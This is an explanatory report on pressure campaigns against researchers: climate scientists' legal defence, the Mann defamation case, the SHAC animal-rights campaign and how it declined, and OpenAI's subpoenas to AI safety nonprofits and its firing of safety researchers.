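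The second experiment repeated the first with older and more varied participants and found the same pattern, but the same team ran both, and no independent replication appears to have been published. Other studies support part of the result, since Australians and Americans both trusted research less when a private company paid for it. But when another team asked scientists what makes a researcher credible, the scientists rated the quality of the methods as much more important than the source of the money. Barnes and colleagues think the results may differ because that team questioned scientists rather than laypeople, or because it asked them to rate what mattered instead of measuring how their opinions changed.

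## Which responses worked?

A response to a harassment campaign can succeed by stopping the attack, keeping the research going, protecting the person, or making sure the public knows what the researchers really found. It may achieve only some of these. Stanton Glantz's research survived an attack that cost him part of his grant. Ben Santer's critics failed to change American climate policy, but he lost most of a summer to them.

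Most of the evidence is individual cases with no comparison group. Scientists tend to ask for help when an attack is at its worst, and some attacks would have died down anyway. People who fought and won are also more likely to tell their stories than people who quietly changed research topics. The evidence is better for the British campaign against animal research, because industry and the police counted incidents for years. But several measures overlapped, which makes it hard to tell which ones worked.

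### Free lawyers for climate scientists

The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund (CSLDF) began in 2011, while Michael Mann was fighting demands for his emails. In January 2012 it became a project of Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, an American nonprofit, which gave it financial and practical support. The announcement, *Climate Science Legal Defense Fund Gets New Backing* (Common Dreams, 2012), said the fund would let colleagues and the public help scientists defend themselves against industry-funded legal attacks.

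The fund's lawyers give free, confidential advice, represent some scientists directly and work with outside lawyers who charge nothing. They also write legal guides and run training sessions. Much of this work no longer concerns emails. The fund has advised federal employees who lost their jobs or were reassigned because of their climate work, and researchers whose critics threatened to sue them for defamation. It also teaches scientists how to avoid defaming others.

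By March 2026 the fund had helped more than 400 people, including a record 72 in 2025, according to CSLDF's *15 Years of Defending Science* (2026). These numbers measure demand for the service, not outcomes. The fund describes outcomes in a few stories with the names changed. CSLDF (2024) describes "Chris", who kept teaching and doing research after months of legal work, though the institution never admitted wrongdoing. CSLDF's *2025 Impact Report* (2025) describes "Dana", a professor whose research had contributed to a court victory over fossil fuel companies. Somebody then sued for access to her work records and private correspondence. The fund says it and another legal team have protected her from the worst of this, but the dispute was not over.

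The research continued in both stories, which is probably the most a defence lawyer can promise. Outsiders cannot check the details because the fund has good reason to keep its clients anonymous. Still, a SLAPP does less damage to someone whose lawyers are free. The fund's lawyers also represent the scientist rather than the university, and the two may want different things, as Mann believed they did in the Virginia records case.

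### Anti-SLAPP laws and research exemptions

Much of the cost of an American lawsuit comes from discovery, the stage when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. An anti-SLAPP law tries to end a weak case before that stage. In the District of Columbia it works like this:

1. The defendant files a special motion to dismiss, showing that the lawsuit is about speech on a matter of public interest.
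2. The court normally pauses discovery.
3. The plaintiff has to produce enough evidence that a jury could reasonably find in their favour.
4. If the plaintiff cannot, the court dismisses the claim and may order the plaintiff to pay the defendant's legal fees.

Such laws can end a suit quickly. California's helped the Center for Countering Digital Hate get X's suit dismissed in eight months, though X appealed. But some states have no such law, and federal courts disagree about whether to apply the state laws, so a plaintiff may be able to choose a court where the defendant has less protection.

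Appeals can also use up the time that the anti-SLAPP law was meant to save. The American Psychological Association published a report on its dealings with the Defense Department over harsh interrogations after the September 11 attacks. Three retired military psychologists sued, saying that the report falsely accused them of promoting torture. A trial court in Washington, D.C., dismissed the suit under the anti-SLAPP law, but an appeals panel reversed the dismissal. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Banks v. Hoffman*, the full appeals court set aside the panel's ruling in January 2024 and unanimously upheld the law in November 2025, but another panel reversed the dismissal again in May 2026. The committee also points out that even a defendant who wins an anti-SLAPP motion has already paid to litigate it.

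Exemptions in records laws have similar limits. Since 2014 British universities have been able to withhold material from unfinished research that they intend to publish, if releasing it early would do harm and the public interest favours waiting. Virginia's exemption kept most of Mann's emails private. But somebody has to find and read the documents before the university can withhold them. The university usually decides whether to claim the exemption, so a scientist with an indifferent employer may get little protection. An exemption for unfinished work also does not protect the data behind a published trial such as PACE.

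A sensible exemption from public records law would protect drafts, raw ideas and candid reviews of other people's work. It would leave records about money open, for reasons that Kevin Folta's emails about Monsanto's donation showed.

Anti-SLAPP laws protect whoever is being sued over their speech. When a scientist sues a critic, the law helps the critic.

### Mann's lawsuit

In July 2012 two writers compared Mann to Jerry Sandusky, a former football coach at Pennsylvania State University whom a jury had just convicted of sexually abusing children. Mann worked at the same university, which had investigated him after the East Anglia emails came out and had cleared him of misconduct. The blogger Rand Simberg made the comparison on the website of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes climate regulation. He wrote that Mann had "molested and tortured data" and argued that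 a university willing to cover up for Sandusky would also cover up for Mann. Two days later the columnist Mark Steyn repeated the comparison on the website of *National Review*, a conservative magazine.

Mann sued both writers and both organisations for defamation on October 22, 2012. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case under the District of Columbia's anti-SLAPP law. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Mann v. National Review II* explains that the first round of appeals came to nothing because Mann had meanwhile amended his complaint. The committee and 28 news organisations then asked the appeals court to hear a second appeal immediately. In December 2016 that court let most of the case go ahead, and in November 2019 the US Supreme Court declined to intervene. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, warning that the case could threaten people's freedom to harshly criticise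 one side of a public debate. Climate Litigation Database's *Mann v. National Review, Inc* quotes him saying that having to go through a trial first "is no small burden".

The parties had argued over early dismissal for more than six years. In 2021 the trial court removed both organisations from the case, leaving only the two writers as defendants.

At the trial in January 2024, American law required Mann to prove that the posts were false and that the writers knew this or had serious doubts about what they wrote. Simberg said he had relied on published criticism of Mann's work and did not trust the official investigations, because the university would want to protect its reputation. Steyn said he stood by every word. Jurors also saw the university's report and one from the National Science Foundation, neither of which had found misconduct. In February they found both writers liable. They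 awarded Mann $1 from each in compensation, plus punitive damages of $1 million from Steyn and $1,000 from Simberg.

Judge Alfred Irving upheld the verdict in March 2025 but cut Steyn's punitive damages from $1 million to $5,000. He wrote in D.C. Superior Court's *Omnibus Order on Defendants' Post-Trial Motions* (2025) that Steyn's conduct still deserved punishment, but that the original award was far more than courts had allowed in similar cases. Mann had not connected any loss of grant money to Steyn's post, but there was some evidence of harm to his reputation. Another scientist, John Abraham, testified that he had left Mann out of a major study, despite needing someone with his expertise, because he feared that others would not want their names beside Mann's.

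Mann also had to pay for the parts of the case he lost. The appeals court threw out three of his seven claims in 2016, two of them over an editorial in *National Review* and one for emotional distress. Under the anti-SLAPP law, the dismissals entitled the defendants to claim legal fees.

Irving also punished Mann and his lawyers for showing the jury an exhibit that gave a loss of grant funding as $9,713,924, when the correct figure was $112,000. They had corrected the number before the trial, but not in front of the jurors. The lawyers said they expected the other side to deal with it, but Irving did not believe them. His D.C. Superior Court *Order Denying Plaintiff's Motion to Reconsider* (2026), issued in January, confirmed his finding of bad faith and set the amounts Mann had to pay.

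| What the court ordered | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | $2 | Steyn and Simberg |
| Punitive damages, Steyn | $5,000, cut from $1 million | Steyn |
| Punitive damages, Simberg | $1,000 | Simberg |
| *National Review*'s legal fees | About $530,000 | Mann, until a settlement cancelled the debt |
| Legal fees of Simberg and the Competitive Enterprise Institute | $477,351 | Mann |
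| Penalty for the exhibit | $28,168 | Mann |

Mann settled with *National Review* in October 2025. He dropped his appeal against the magazine, and it gave up its claim to legal fees, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sanctions Award to Defendants in Mann v. Steyn Defamation Case* (2026). The timing was good for Mann. He had been hoping the appeals court would strike down the anti-SLAPP law, but two weeks after the settlement it upheld the law in the psychologists' case.

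The January 2026 order seems to have allowed the remaining appeals to proceed. No ruling on them appears to have been published by November 2026. As things stand, Mann is due $6,002 and owes about $505,500, not including his own legal fees.

Mann (2025), in *Update on NRO Defamation Litigation*, stressed that the verdict stands and hoped it would help other scientists facing malicious attacks. After hearing both sides, a jury found that the two writers had defamed him, and the judge agreed that the evidence supported this. The verdict may also make other writers more careful, though nobody can count the posts they decide not to publish.

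But Mann waited more than eleven years for a verdict on two blog posts, and it did not lead Steyn to retract his. The court's ruling on the exhibit also gave critics who had long accused Mann of misleading people with numbers something to quote. A scientist with a strong case over one false statement might do better to sue over that statement alone, since Mann's weaker claims helped create a debt far larger than his award. Most scientists could not afford the risk of suing at all.

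### How Huntingdon Life Sciences survived

Huntingdon Life Sciences, near Cambridge, tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other companies. Activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) in 1999 to close it. SHAC put much of its effort into secondary targeting. Organisers published the names of Huntingdon's shareholders, banks, customers and suppliers. Supporters then protested outside their offices and homes, and some sent threats or set fire to cars. More than 250 companies cut ties with Huntingdon, according to *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign* (Ellefsen and Busher, 2020).

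Frightening a supplier took very little effort. In March 2000 SHAC wrote to Huntingdon's 1,700 private British shareholders threatening protests, and hundreds sold their shares immediately. IR Impact's *That sinking feeling* (2001) reports that a 70-year-old who didn't sell found protesters outside his home with pictures of beagle puppies. A former activist told Ellefsen and Busher about a protest by ten people at a company's champagne reception in London. One got in and kicked over a table, and the company dropped Huntingdon. Banks and caterers had many other customers, so keeping Huntingdon was rarely worth this trouble.

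By January 2001 Huntingdon was close to collapse. Royal Bank of Scotland had withdrawn its support, but after the government intervened, the bank agreed to write off £11 million of debt. American investors stepped in, and the financial regulator let them remain anonymous, the Progress Educational Trust reported. When other banks left, the government arranged a Bank of England account for Huntingdon that could handle more than £100 million in receipts and payments a year, according to The Independent's *Bank of England agrees to bail out animal testing company*. After activists later drove away the insurance broker Marsh, the government itself insured Huntingdon. It had never insured a commercial firm before, except against terrorism, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Huntingdon bail-out*.

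These measures did not stop the attacks, and in February 2001 somebody beat the company's managing director with a pickaxe handle outside his home. But the measures kept the business open by replacing the services activists had cut off, and SHAC never came as close to closing Huntingdon again. The government stepped in because it feared losing an industry. Few targets could expect such help, and a small research group could not count on it.

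### What reduced the attacks?

Britain took several measures against the people behind the intimidation. In April 2003 Huntingdon won an injunction under an anti-harassment law. The injunction banned protests at employees' homes and kept protesters out of a wide zone around the company's sites, according to Indymedia UK's *Huntingdon Injunction stumbles at the last hurdle* (2007), an account by campaigners who opposed it. Other companies obtained injunctions too. In 2004, after Japanese drug companies threatened to leave the country, the government told the police to treat the problem as national. A 2005 law created specific offences for interfering with the business of an animal research organisation and for intimidating people connected with one.

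The drug industry's trade association counted "home visits", when protesters made a disturbance outside the home of somebody linked to animal research:

| Period | Home visits | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 135 | Government rescues Huntingdon's banking |
| 2003 | 259 | Huntingdon wins its injunction in April |
| January to June 2004 | 110 | Police begin to coordinate nationally during the year |
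| July to December 2004 | 70 | Activists rob a grave in Staffordshire |
| January to June 2005 | 34 | Parliament passes the new law |
| July to December 2005 | About 20 | The law takes effect |
| 2006 | 20 | Courts jail several leading activists |

The half-year counts come from Pharmafile's *Animal rights and wrongs* (2005), and most of the annual counts come from The Independent's *Collapse in support for animal rights extremist attacks*. The figure for late 2005 is an estimate because published totals for that year differ slightly.

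The trade association credited the improvement to the new law, together with better policing. The timing doesn't support treating the law as the main cause. Visits had already fallen to a rate of 68 a year before it took effect, and that drop was about four-fifths of the total fall between 2003 and 2006. Activists may have become more careful once they knew the law was coming, but that cannot explain the drop in early 2004. Most of the long prison sentences came after the law took effect.

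Injunctions and coordinated policing fit the timing better. *Assessing the challenge of policing animal rights extremism in the UK* (Mills, 2012) emphasises both, along with police powers to move protesters away from homes. Mills worked in a national police unit during the period, so he had inside knowledge but also a reason to think well of the police. Huntingdon's injunction did not end the visits by itself, since 2003 was the worst year on record.

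Public disgust may have helped as well. In October 2004 activists stole the remains of Gladys Hammond, a relative of the family that ran a guinea pig farm, and kept them to make the family close it. The family gave in the following year, but campaigners later told Ellefsen and Busher, as well as *The Independent*, that the theft had been a disaster for their movement. It could have contributed to the decline in 2005, but it came too late to explain the earlier decline.

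The prosecutions did more to prevent a revival. On May 1, 2007, about 700 officers raided addresses in Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium and arrested around 30 people, including SHAC's founders. Courts convicted the leaders of conspiracy to blackmail, and in January 2009 seven people received a total of 50 years in prison. Police recorded more than 145 incidents at homes in 2006 and fewer than five in 2010. These figures probably include milder protests that the industry didn't count. The investigation cost about £4 million.

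Serious attacks on Huntingdon's associates increased in mainland Europe in 2009 while they were declining in Britain. This suggests that British policing mattered, because a general loss of enthusiasm would have reduced attacks everywhere. The comparison is imperfect, though, because some British activists had begun to travel, so part of the decline in Britain came from attacks moving to other countries.

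Ellefsen and Busher don't think policing explains everything. They interviewed 20 organisers, most of whom had been to prison, and found that many had concluded for themselves that they needed public support. Harsher policing also pushed some people in the movement's underground towards more serious crimes. Visits and threats fell in 2005, but activists still planted eight incendiary devices and injured people in six attacks, according to Pharmafile's *Big drop in animal rights attacks* (2006).

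The same article reports that threatening messages fell from 108 in 2004 to 36 in 2005, while the number of companies that agreed to stop working with animal researchers fell only from 113 to 103. People were safer, but secondary targeting still worked almost as well as before, so threats alone are an incomplete measure of success.

Lawful protest suffered too. Mills counted 872 animal rights demonstrations in 2009 and 542 in 2010, and only 3% of those in 2010 involved any crime. He concluded that the police had sometimes failed to distinguish activists from extremists, and that people had become afraid to protest. Corporate Watch's *Crackdown on Anti-Corporate Dissent* (2009) went further and called the prosecutions political. That is hard to accept where the defendants had sent threats to suppliers' homes, but peaceful protesters were still deterred. Huntingdon was still operating when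 SHAC closed in 2014.

### The end of silence about animal research

For years British universities responded to the danger of attacks by saying as little as possible about their animal research. Many would not confirm that they had animal laboratories, and press officers removed any mention of animals from news about medical advances. Scientists had reason to be afraid. In 1990 a bomb under the car of Max Headley, a physiologist in Bristol, damaged his hearing and injured a baby in a pushchair.

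Students were among the first to speak up publicly for animal research. In early 2006 activists were trying to stop Oxford University from building a new animal laboratory. Laurie Pycroft, a 16-year-old passing one of their demonstrations, held a one-person protest in favour of the research. Oxford students then organised a supporting march, called Pro-Test, although the university's security staff advised people to stay away. Tom Holder, one of the organisers, estimated that it drew three times as many people as a rally against animal research the same day. In Times Higher Education's *Why animal researchers are ending their silence* (2014), Holder recalls that far more scientists joined a second march four months later.

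Home visits had already fallen by more than three-quarters before the first march, so it seems more likely that safety made it easier for scientists to speak out than the reverse. The marches may still have encouraged officials, and Holder thinks they persuaded the government and the police to take the threat seriously.

Universities and companies took longer to respond. By 2012 activists had shifted to targeting firms that transported laboratory animals. The ferry company Stena Line stopped carrying them, which closed their last commercial sea route into Britain. When the science minister asked transport companies to explain themselves, they replied that few people defended animal research, so they saw no reason to defend it on scientists' behalf. Polls that year showed that support for using animals in medical research had fallen to 66%, from 76% two years earlier.

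This led to the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research, launched in May 2014. Universities, charities and companies that signed it promised to acknowledge that they use animals, explain why and answer questions about it. Preparing it took more than a year and a half, partly because some universities worried about security and some small charities about the cost.

The Concordat was a response to silence about animal research, which had left suppliers with no public reason to stay and let campaigners describe the research however they liked. It cannot have ended the violence, which had almost disappeared several years earlier. Early signs were encouraging. The Science Media Centre, which kept in touch with scientists who had spoken publicly about animal research, said none had been attacked in recent years. But those scientists were speaking after the most dangerous activists had gone to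 prison, so their experience is weak evidence of how safe it would have been to speak out in 2003.

### Employers and help services

A university can prepare for harassment with a protocol that names someone a researcher can call at any hour, specifies who judges whether a threat is serious, and lets a colleague read abusive messages so that the target doesn't have to. The protocol can also set out when the university will pay for a lawyer or make a public statement. Otherwise the researcher has to negotiate these things during a crisis, often with managers who would rather not deal with the problem.

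Several organisations now offer help of this kind. The Researcher Support Consortium, an American project, provides advice and model policies for researchers, universities and funders. In the Netherlands, WetenschapVeilig ("SafeScience") opened in 2022 with the backing of the universities, the national academy and the main research funder. Scientists can report threats to the service, which puts them in touch with the right people at their own institution. Germany's Scicomm-Support, which began in 2023, gives personal advice by telephone to scientists and communicators who face attacks.

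The Dutch approach quickly connects researchers with an employer that can pay for guards and lawyers, but it works only if the employer is willing to help. The German telephone line can help researchers who don't trust their university, but its advisers can't order the university to act. Counting calls would show how many people want these services. Finding out whether the services make researchers safer or keep them in research would require following similar researchers with and without access to help.

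The closest evidence comes from the Griffith University survey, in which the effect of intimidation depended partly on whether senior managers had been supportive. This suggests that employer support helps, but people who coped well may also remember their managers more kindly. The different outcomes for the Stanford and Washington misinformation research teams also suggest that formal support can't replace a secure job.

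Joint statements from colleagues take little effort and have a mixed record. The scientists who backed Herbert Needleman asked for one specific thing, an open hearing, and he got it, though his university was under other pressure too. The Nobel laureates who protested the cancellation of EcoHealth Alliance's grant achieved less. A statement can't physically protect anyone, as the Rothamsted scientists knew, but it can show a nervous employer that the target has support.

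### Reply, silence or withdrawal

Silence sometimes protects individual scientists. Colin Blakemore, the Oxford neuroscientist who for years was almost alone in defending animal research publicly, endured more than a decade of death threats, violent protests and a parcel bomb. Colleagues who kept quiet mostly avoided this. But their silence left animal research with too few defenders when its opponents later pressured ferry companies to stop carrying laboratory animals.

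Withdrawal also helps the person more than the field. In 2006 Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), understandably gave up research on primates after a long campaign that included threats to his children. Three years later extremists firebombed the car of David Jentsch, another UCLA neuroscientist. Ringach's decision plainly had not satisfied the people who opposed primate research, though it did not necessarily cause that attack.

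The British record is clearer. Before SHAC, activists had closed a series of smaller targets, including a beagle breeder in 1997 and a cat farm in 1999. The organisers took each closure as proof that the method worked, and within months of closing the cat farm they chose Huntingdon as their next target. A target that gives in may protect itself but make the next campaign more likely. This is a strong reason for an industry or a government to share the burden of resisting, since it is unfair to expect one farmer or one bank to bear it for everyone else.

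The evidence on public replies is weaker. Scientists who answer their attackers are probably more confident and better supported than those who don't, so their later success may have little to do with the reply. A reply can also spread a false accusation to people who had never heard it.

An independent response, such as the National Academies' review of Mann's graph, has usually been more convincing than the target's own. The independence has to be visible, however, and in the East Anglia inquiries it was not visible enough.

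Scientists can speak publicly about their work without answering every insult. In 2014 an American federation of biology societies advised animal researchers to limit the personal information that strangers could find about them, and also to explain their work to people in their own communities. The two are compatible because scientists can tell the public what it needs to know about their work without revealing where they live.

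## What pressure have AI companies and their backers put on safety groups?

The best-documented pressure came from OpenAI. In 2025, during a legal fight with Elon Musk, it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. People in the AI industry have also put more than $100 million into a political group that opposes much AI regulation. In 2026, members of Congress challenged OpenAI over its dismissal of three safety researchers.

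### The lawsuit behind the subpoenas

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders included Musk and Sam Altman, now its chief executive. Musk later left and started a competing AI company. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had put business ahead of its commitment to benefit humanity. By then OpenAI was exploring a new corporate structure, which critics feared would weaken the nonprofit's control over the business.

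In February 2025 Musk offered to buy OpenAI for $97.4 billion, and its board unanimously refused. Two months later the company countersued, calling the offer a "fake takeover bid" and asking the court to stop Musk's "continued attacks" (OpenAI, 2025). A judge let the counterclaims go ahead in August. OpenAI also told the court that Musk had approached Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, about the bid (Fortune, 2025).

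OpenAI was therefore accusing Musk of harassing it, and had a lawful reason to ask others what they knew. If Musk had secretly paid for campaigns against the company, the payments would have been evidence for its counterclaims.

### Who received them

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees, received a subpoena in early August, and that its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received one in his own name. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

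On August 19 a process server knocked on Tyler Johnston's door in Oklahoma. Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies and had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. He was away, so two 15-page subpoenas reached him by email, one for himself and one for the organisation. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, named five more recipients:

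- the San Francisco Foundation, a grant maker
- the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, and whose president, Max Tegmark, also received a subpoena personally
- Ekō, a campaign group that had run a petition on OpenAI's nonprofit mission
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology
- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity.

Encode had played a small part in the lawsuit by filing an amicus brief, a legal argument from someone who is not a party to the case, that supported some of Musk's points. Ekō, Legal Advocates and the Midas Project had not filed one, according to Michael Page, a former litigator. Page once worked at OpenAI and had since campaigned against the restructuring alongside several of the groups. He pointed out that all four groups had campaigned publicly against the restructuring.

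### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published the nine demands made to Calvin, and *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces them in full. OpenAI wanted to check the claim that Musk, perhaps with Meta's help, was behind its critics. The table compares each demand with that claim.

| What OpenAI demanded | In proportion? |
|---|---|
| Any part Musk played in founding Encode | Yes |
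| Any coordination with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute over OpenAI or the lawsuit | Mostly; the institute was a fellow critic, not a competitor |
| Messages exchanged with the same people about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Mostly, for the same reason |
| Any money from Musk, given or discussed | Yes |
| Every funder of Encode, with amounts and dates | No; the claim concerned Musk |
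| Everything about OpenAI's governance and structure, and possible changes to them | No; this covered all of Encode's work on the restructuring |
| Everything about SB 53, a California AI safety bill, or its potential impact on OpenAI | No; the lawsuit was not about the bill |
| Any part Musk played in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| Anything about the February bid, or any other bid for OpenAI | Mostly; the bid was part of the counterclaims |

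OpenAI had some reason to ask about the Future of Life Institute, because Musk gave it $10 million in 2015. But OpenAI would have learned the most about its opponents from the three demands that clearly fail the test, those about who paid them, who talked to them and how they lobbied. Johnston received similar demands about funders and the restructuring. He said complying would in practice have meant naming everyone his group had talked to about the restructuring, including reporters, congressional staff and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI reportedly asked Legal Advocates about two other California bills, one of which might have blocked the restructuring.

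The demand about SB 53 is the hardest to defend. California's legislature was still debating the bill, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. OpenAI was lobbying too, urging the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Calvin thought this could exempt OpenAI from the main requirements. Kwon said the company "did not oppose SB53" and had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other standards. On either account, OpenAI was using a lawsuit about something else to request the private correspondence of people on the other side of a legislative debate.

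### OpenAI's explanation

Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company. He thought it odd that a safety group would side with Musk, and said that this, together with funding that Encode had not fully disclosed, "raises legitimate questions about what is going on". He described the subpoena as a routine step and not an accusation against anyone. He added that the deputy was working for a process-serving firm, and that OpenAI had been told someone phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

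He gave a similar reason for the other groups. They had opposed the restructuring after Musk sued, and he said some were newly formed, so OpenAI wanted to know who funded them and whether they were coordinating. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for the company, said the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. The groups denied any ties to Musk or Meta.

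Companies do hide behind citizens' groups, as Philip Morris did repeatedly in its campaign against Stanton Glantz, so the suspicion was not absurd. But OpenAI seems to have had little evidence beyond the groups' opposition to its plans, which many people opposed for their own reasons. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, said that most people working on AI safety were sceptical of the restructuring. Page noted that all four groups he discussed had publicly criticised Musk, and that Encode's brief stated who had funded it. That statement may not have covered every donor to Encode, so Kwon could still fairly say that he did not know all of its funders. But Page also pointed out that companies have no general right to know who funds their critics.

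The San Francisco Foundation's case raises doubts about OpenAI's account. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, told Field that months before the subpoena arrived, the foundation had met OpenAI's representatives and told them it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. OpenAI was entitled to check that claim, but it also asked for everything the foundation had on OpenAI's structure and governance.

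Kwon complained that critics had seized on the word "all". His best argument was that lawyers often begin by demanding all documents and then narrow the demand in negotiation. Large companies do sue each other this way, but a group with one employee has to find a lawyer before it can negotiate. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the approach might suit a fight between "behemoths" but was "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits. He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

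Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, was among the critics inside the company, writing publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us" and thought OpenAI should take part in debates about regulation, but he warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He wrote that power goes wrong through many borderline choices that nobody challenges, and that his post was such a challenge.

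Calvin believes that OpenAI used the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. The journalist Timothy Lee, who said he had covered such cases for 20 years without seeing a company behave this way, offered another plausible explanation, that OpenAI may have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. The timing does not settle the question, because the subpoenas arrived while legislators were debating SB 53 and state officials were reviewing the restructuring, but OpenAI's counterclaims were also moving forward that month. The tobacco files showed what Philip Morris staff intended, but nothing comparable from OpenAI is public. The wording of the demands proves that the company asked for too much, but not that anyone there set out to silence the groups. Kwon did, however, defend the demands instead of withdrawing them.

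### What the subpoenas cost

Encode objected formally and handed over nothing. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that Encode told OpenAI it received no funding from Musk, and that OpenAI had not responded. According to Kwon, Calvin's lawyer denied having some of the material and refused to answer other demands. Lawyers represented Encode free of charge, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He still called the episode the "most stressful period of my professional life". He kept quiet about the details until the governor signed SB 53, because he did not want a quarrel with OpenAI to distract from the bill.

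Johnston also found a lawyer, and learned that he did not have to produce everything OpenAI wanted. The Midas Project had helped to publish *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report that drew on confidential conversations with former employees. If Johnston had complied in full, he would have given up his own privacy and revealed those employees' identities to OpenAI.

The most lasting damage Johnston described was being unable to get insurance. After receiving the subpoenas, he applied for cover against legal costs, and every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one said it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. Animal rights campaigners had to frighten away Huntingdon Life Sciences' insurance broker, but nobody has suggested that OpenAI contacted the insurers Johnston approached, who could see the risk for themselves.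 This is one man's account, and a new group with a tiny budget might have struggled to get such cover anyway.

The court restrained OpenAI's search for evidence only in part. In August 2025 a magistrate judge who had allowed the company to look into Musk's bid reconsidered, "having seen the scope of the discovery" it was attempting. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that by the end of the month the judge had blocked further inquiries into the bid and any role Meta had played in it, at least for the time being. The ruling did not address whether a charity must name its donors, though critics have cited the judge's remarks against the nonprofit subpoenas. The Future of Life Institute received its subpoena on October 2, more than a month after the ruling. Kwon said soon afterwards that the period for gathering evidence had closed with most of OpenAI's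 questions unanswered.

Neither side's larger plans suffered much. SB 53 became law in September 2025. In October the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved OpenAI's restructuring, with conditions on oversight. A coalition of more than 60 organisations, including the San Francisco Foundation, kept pressing the company over its charitable assets. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that OpenAI's nonprofit arm had meanwhile awarded $450,000 to a coalition member, PICO California, without any unusual limits on the group's advocacy. The grant counts against the idea that OpenAI was punishing everyone who opposed it. But Robert Ross, who had served on the commission that advised OpenAI on its charitable work, called the subpoenas "distressing" and worried about the signal they sent to other nonprofits.

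Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial on April 27, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). OpenAI won because Musk had sued too late, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang agrees with Plaintiffs’ motion to get depositions* (2026) noted in May. That defence did not depend on who funded Encode or the Midas Project.

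### Leading the Future

While OpenAI was asking who funded its critics, AI investors and executives were funding a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The group's early backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Decoder reported that it had raised more than $100 million by the autumn of 2025. The group said it faced a "vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment" and create a patchwork of regulation.

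In November 2025 it chose its first target, Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly who was running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill that set safety requirements for the largest AI developers.

Spending money to defeat Bores is ordinary politics. He was running for office, so his record on AI was a proper subject for advertisements, including hostile and expensive ones. The campaign may have made other legislators nervous about sponsoring similar bills, but all campaign spending has that effect. Supporters of regulation spend money too. In February 2026 Anthropic, an AI company that competes with OpenAI, announced a $20 million donation to a political group that favours AI safeguards. Leading the Future would go beyond ordinary politics if it targeted the researchers who advise politicians like Bores, for example by complaining to their employers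 or publishing their addresses.

### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

In October 2026 a dispute began over OpenAI's dismissal of three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company had reportedly checked their personal phones before dismissing them. It found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research.

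OpenAI said it fired the three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. They said they had never shared the company's confidential information with outsiders.

On October 29, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the firings. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. The lawmakers asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and gave the company until November 13 to answer.

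The lawmakers connected the dismissals to a security breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the letter, which cited *The New York Times*, the executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. If that is right, OpenAI's staff had safety concerns that outsiders had good reason to hear about, but it does not show that Korbak, Balesni or Wang shared any of them with outsiders.

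AI companies have real secrets and may dismiss employees who leak them. But disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because many people use them for ordinary privacy. They also delete the record that could have shown who was right. Without the messages or OpenAI's internal findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the company enforced a reasonable rule or punished three researchers for talking to a critic.

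Either way, other employees now know that a private conversation with an outside safety researcher can become part of a disciplinary case. Some will probably stop having these conversations, including lawful ones about published work. That would hurt groups like Redwood, which have no legal right to inspect the companies they study and learn a good deal from people who work there.

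## What has the political campaign against AI safety consisted of?

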